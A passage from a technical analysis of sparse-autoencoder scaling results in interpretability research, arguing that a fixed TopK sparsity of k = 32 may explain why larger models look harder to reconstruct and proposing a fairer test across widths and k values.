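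| Large | 64 | 32 | about 500,000 |
| Large | 64 | 64 | 1,000 |

At k = 32, an autoencoder with one latent per feature can represent only half the features present in each of the large model's activations, so it leaves about half of each activation's squared length unexplained. It can do better only by giving latents to combinations of features. If nearly every pair of features has its own latent, 32 latents can cover 64 features, but there are almost 500,000 pairs. Someone who looked only at k = 32 would conclude that the larger model had hundreds of times as many features.

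Real activations are less tidy, but under the GPT-4 joint law, a higher k can also replace a large increase in width. If larger models need a higher k, much of their apparent need for latents could disappear at that higher k.

A related problem is that larger models usually have longer activation vectors, so k = 32 is a smaller share of the available dimensions. For activations with no structure, the error at k = 1 falls roughly as n^(−2/d), where n is the number of latents and d is the activation dimension. Choosing k latents at once gives about n^k combinations, which changes this to roughly n^(−2k/d) when k is much smaller than d. Doubling d at fixed k therefore halves the exponent on pure noise. If part of each activation behaves like noise, a larger model would have a flatter curve even if its structured part were no more complicated, which matches the second half of the published finding.

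Normalisation is a less likely explanation. The error measure Gao and colleagues used already corrects for differences in overall size and mean vector, but not for differences in how variance is spread over directions. If a few directions hold most of the variance, an autoencoder can get a low normalised error by reconstructing little else. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, reports that R² (explained variance) can rise with scale at fixed sparsity because activation variance grows, while reconstructions preserve the model's behaviour less well. The post presents this as a warning about the measure, not as a scaling law. Such an effect would make larger models look easier to reconstruct, so it would hide Gao and colleagues' result rather than create it.

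Some independent evidence supports the basic observation. Koriagin and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on three Qwen3 models, giving every autoencoder 32,000 latents, a k of 32 and 1.28 billion training tokens. The best explained variance was 0.796 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.743 for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the middle-sized model in between. The largest model therefore had 26 percent more unexplained variance than the smallest. If its error fell with width at the apparent exponent of 0.10 measured on Llama, it would need about ten times as many latents to match the smallest model's error.

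This experiment retests only the ordering. With one width per model, it can't measure how many latents each model needs or whether the exponent gets worse. It shares the original's main weakness, since k stayed at 32 for every model. It also adds new ones, since each configuration had one run and all models used the same learning rate and token budget, so the larger model's autoencoder may have been further from convergence.

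A comparison of two Gemma 2 models gives no sign that model size lowers the exponent independently of curvature. Zaher and colleagues used the 2B model alone to fit a line predicting a layer's exponent from its curvature, then applied that line to the 9B model. It explained 92.0 percent of the variation there, while the best line fitted to the 9B model explained 92.9 percent. If the larger model had much lower exponents at the same curvature, the 2B line would have explained noticeably less. Size could still matter by changing the geometry, and the two models' exponents cover different ranges of width.

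The observation that larger models in the GPT-4 family were harder to reconstruct at k = 32 therefore stands, and the Qwen3 results point the same way. The further claim that larger models contain more features, and so need larger dictionaries, hasn't had a fair test. A fair test would train autoencoders of several widths on each subject model at several values of k, then compare the models at equal k, at an equal ratio of k to d, and at the k where probing works best for each. If the larger models need more latents in all three comparisons, a fixed k can't be the explanation.
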